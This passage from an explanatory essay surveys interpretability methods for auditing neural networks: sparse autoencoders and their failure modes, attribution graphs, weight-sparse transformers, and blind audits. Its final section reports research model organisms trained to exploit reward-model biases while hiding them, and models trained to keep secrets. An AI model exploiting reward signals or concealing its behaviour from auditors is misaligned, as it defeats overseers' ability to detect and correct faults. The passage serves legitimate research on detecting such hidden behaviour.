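Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of units, and each z is the amount of that direction present in the current input. Training keeps the reconstruction error small and penalises the total of the z values, so that only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call each direction a feature, but it is learned during training, not recorded by someone like an applicant's income.

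Suppose a layer has two units but represents three concepts: phone applications as (1, 0), self-employment as (0, 1) and debt as (0.6, 0.8). Neither unit alone represents debt, and a letter about debt might produce activations of (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild these numbers as 3 parts phone and 4 parts self-employment, which total 7, or as 5 parts debt. The penalty is lower for the second answer, which is correct for this letter. But a letter from a self-employed person who applied by phone could produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would represent it as debt too.

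A person inspects a learned feature on a page that lists the passages that activate it most strongly. There are usually tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model write a short label for each page. A second language model, given only the label, then predicts which other passages will activate the feature, and the share it gets right is the label's score. Early work on small language models found learned features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

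In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for auditors because a fault that affects few people may depend on a rare feature that the autoencoder missed and that therefore has no page to inspect.

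The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. The results also depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. When all the features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none.

### Random networks with plausible features

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights to see whether its heat maps changed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to feature pages (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomized weights. A random copy can't write a sentence, so the features learned from it shouldn't reveal any sophisticated computation.

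In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where the same token entered the network as different random numbers each time. This suggests that labels for the random copies scored well because every "river" in a text normally enters the network as the same numbers, and even random weights can pass that regularity on. An autoencoder can then find a "river" feature and a language model can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

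The learned features differed between trained and random networks in a way the scores did not measure. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented abstract ideas, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. An auditor who finds a feature for "debt" can therefore check whether it also responds to "arrears" and "owes the bank".

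Heap and colleagues recommend including a random network as a routine baseline. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and they cite earlier work in which trained networks did better than random ones, including a study of one-layer language models and another of chess-playing networks. In their own results, the gap was wider for the smallest Pythia model.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each direction started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. The results for a version with random parts were close to those for a fully trained autoencoder on all four common measures:

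| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one learned feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit held the directions only partly in place. Each could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the rebuilding score dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts dropped from a little over 0.7 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a rejection of autoencoders. That seems fair, but an auditor still can't tell from a convincing feature page, or from the feature's score, whether the network uses the feature. To find out, the auditor has to change the feature's activation, see whether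 the output changes, and compare the effect with that of a random direction.

### Tracing one answer

A list of learned features doesn't show how they lead to an answer. To show this, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time.

The researchers first trained a replacement for part of the network, using 30 million learned features in place of the original units. Reading every feature's page for ten seconds would take more than 40 working years, so each graph covers only the features that are active for one prompt. For that prompt, the program uses the original network's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, and adds error terms to correct for any difference between the replacement and the original. It calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and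 the output, draws the features as nodes joined by arrows, and removes nodes with little influence. A person then reads the feature pages, labels the nodes and merges those with related meanings.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the network for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, arrows led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". Another arrow ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the network seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut. To test this, they returned to the original network, suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, which changed the answer to Sacramento.

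They also found that the model sometimes plans ahead when it writes verse. Before it began a line that would end in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and when they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement may have lacked the necessary features.

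The Anthropic researchers who developed the method informally estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples all come from that quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues believe that even in these they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The graph describes a replacement for the original network and, like any surrogate, the replacement may reach the right answer by a different route. Experiments on the original network reduce this risk, especially because the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. The researchers consider a change in the model's output the best evidence, because the experimental method itself produces part of the effect on other features.

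Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that graphs of this kind don't fully explain the attention patterns, which the program copies unchanged. The general connections between features are also so noisy that each prompt needs its own graph to give a clear picture. An auditor who understood why a model refused one applicant would therefore need a new graph for the next applicant.

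### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the replacement by training a network that is easier to read. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had very few connections to trace.

The networks were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, a group of units and connections, that could still do the task when every other unit was held at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

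In one task, the network must close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the closing one. The network can still do the task with everything outside the circuit removed, but removing the circuit severely damages its performance.

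Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that the network would treat long nested lists as simple ones, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The complete network did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. The successful prediction is some of the best evidence that inspecting a network's internals can reveal a fault.

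However, the evidence comes from very simple tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of comparable ability. The researchers don't expect sparse networks to match the most capable models, and they acknowledge that those models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

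One possible way round this problem is to train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate each network's activations into the other's. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark. Passing that change across the link made the ordinary network much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

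Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a sparse network people could read without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places in a short computer program. A good description covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out the rest. Suppose removing a weight raises the network's prediction error by 0.010. If restoring it only in the described places leaves 0.001 of the increase, those places account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second. Here both are 90%, which is above the pass mark of 75%.

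They then repeated the test on ten samples of new text, and counted a description only if it passed reliably:

| Network | Weights described, on the original text | Weights described, reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the weights that aren't zero. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse networks, 12% to 31%. On the strict test, sparse networks are far more readable than ordinary ones, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Pythia's drop from 12.0% to 0.4% shows the risk of judging an explanation by the examples that suggested it. Nearly all of those descriptions fitted the first text by chance, much as the income rule fitted four loans. Even a description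 that passes the test covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Looking for planted behaviour in a language model

Researchers have also planted faults in language models, as others did in image classifiers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit fictional biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned about the biases from its training documents, and further training discouraged it from mentioning them.

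Lindsey and colleagues examined this model with attribution graphs and found a learned feature for the biases. It was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the dialogue format. Suppressing this feature and related ones greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour:

| Behaviour | Before | After suppressing the features |
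|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Tells someone who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |

Suppressing the bias features changed a suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, but the graph also contained stronger routes to "chocolate" that didn't pass through those features. An auditor who removed only the bias features might therefore leave part of the preference for chocolate in place.

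Lindsey and colleagues knew what the model's creators had planted, so this was not a blind test. They could recognise the feature partly because its page consisted of passages about the biases. Somebody with access to the training documents might have found those passages with an ordinary text search.

In more recent blind audits, the auditor is usually an AI agent, which can repeat the search many times. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an agent a model with a hidden behaviour and measures how often the agent identifies it with different tools. Some tools help the agent question the model, and others display the model's internal activations. Tools that organised the questioning gave the best results. In one group of models, tools for looking inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% with the agent's basic tools to 46.9%, but in another group they made almost no difference. Some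 behaviours, such as flattery, also showed up in ordinary replies, so no special tool was needed to find them.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for medical models with planted biases. The agent could always question the model, and it could use up to two of its turns to inspect the model's internals. All three internal tools helped it find biases about race. But one of them, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction and shows how the replies change, lowered the agent's score by 0.21 for biases about age. The agent's score from questioning alone had a correlation of 0.79 with the model's tendency to state its bias in words. Internal tools should therefore be most useful with a model that does not state its bias.

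The logit lens is a simple tool that shows the token a network would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses it on models trained to keep a secret, because a word may be present in the middle layers even if the model omits it from its reply. The auditor, a smaller language model, receives some information about the secret in advance, so its task is easier than an open search.

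All these researchers planted behaviour that their tools had some chance of finding, but in theory a network can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would reveal. The success rates also come from AI agents reading the tools' output. A person looking at the same feature pages might notice things an agent misses, or might accept a plausible label too quickly, as the data scientist did with the spike at age 38.
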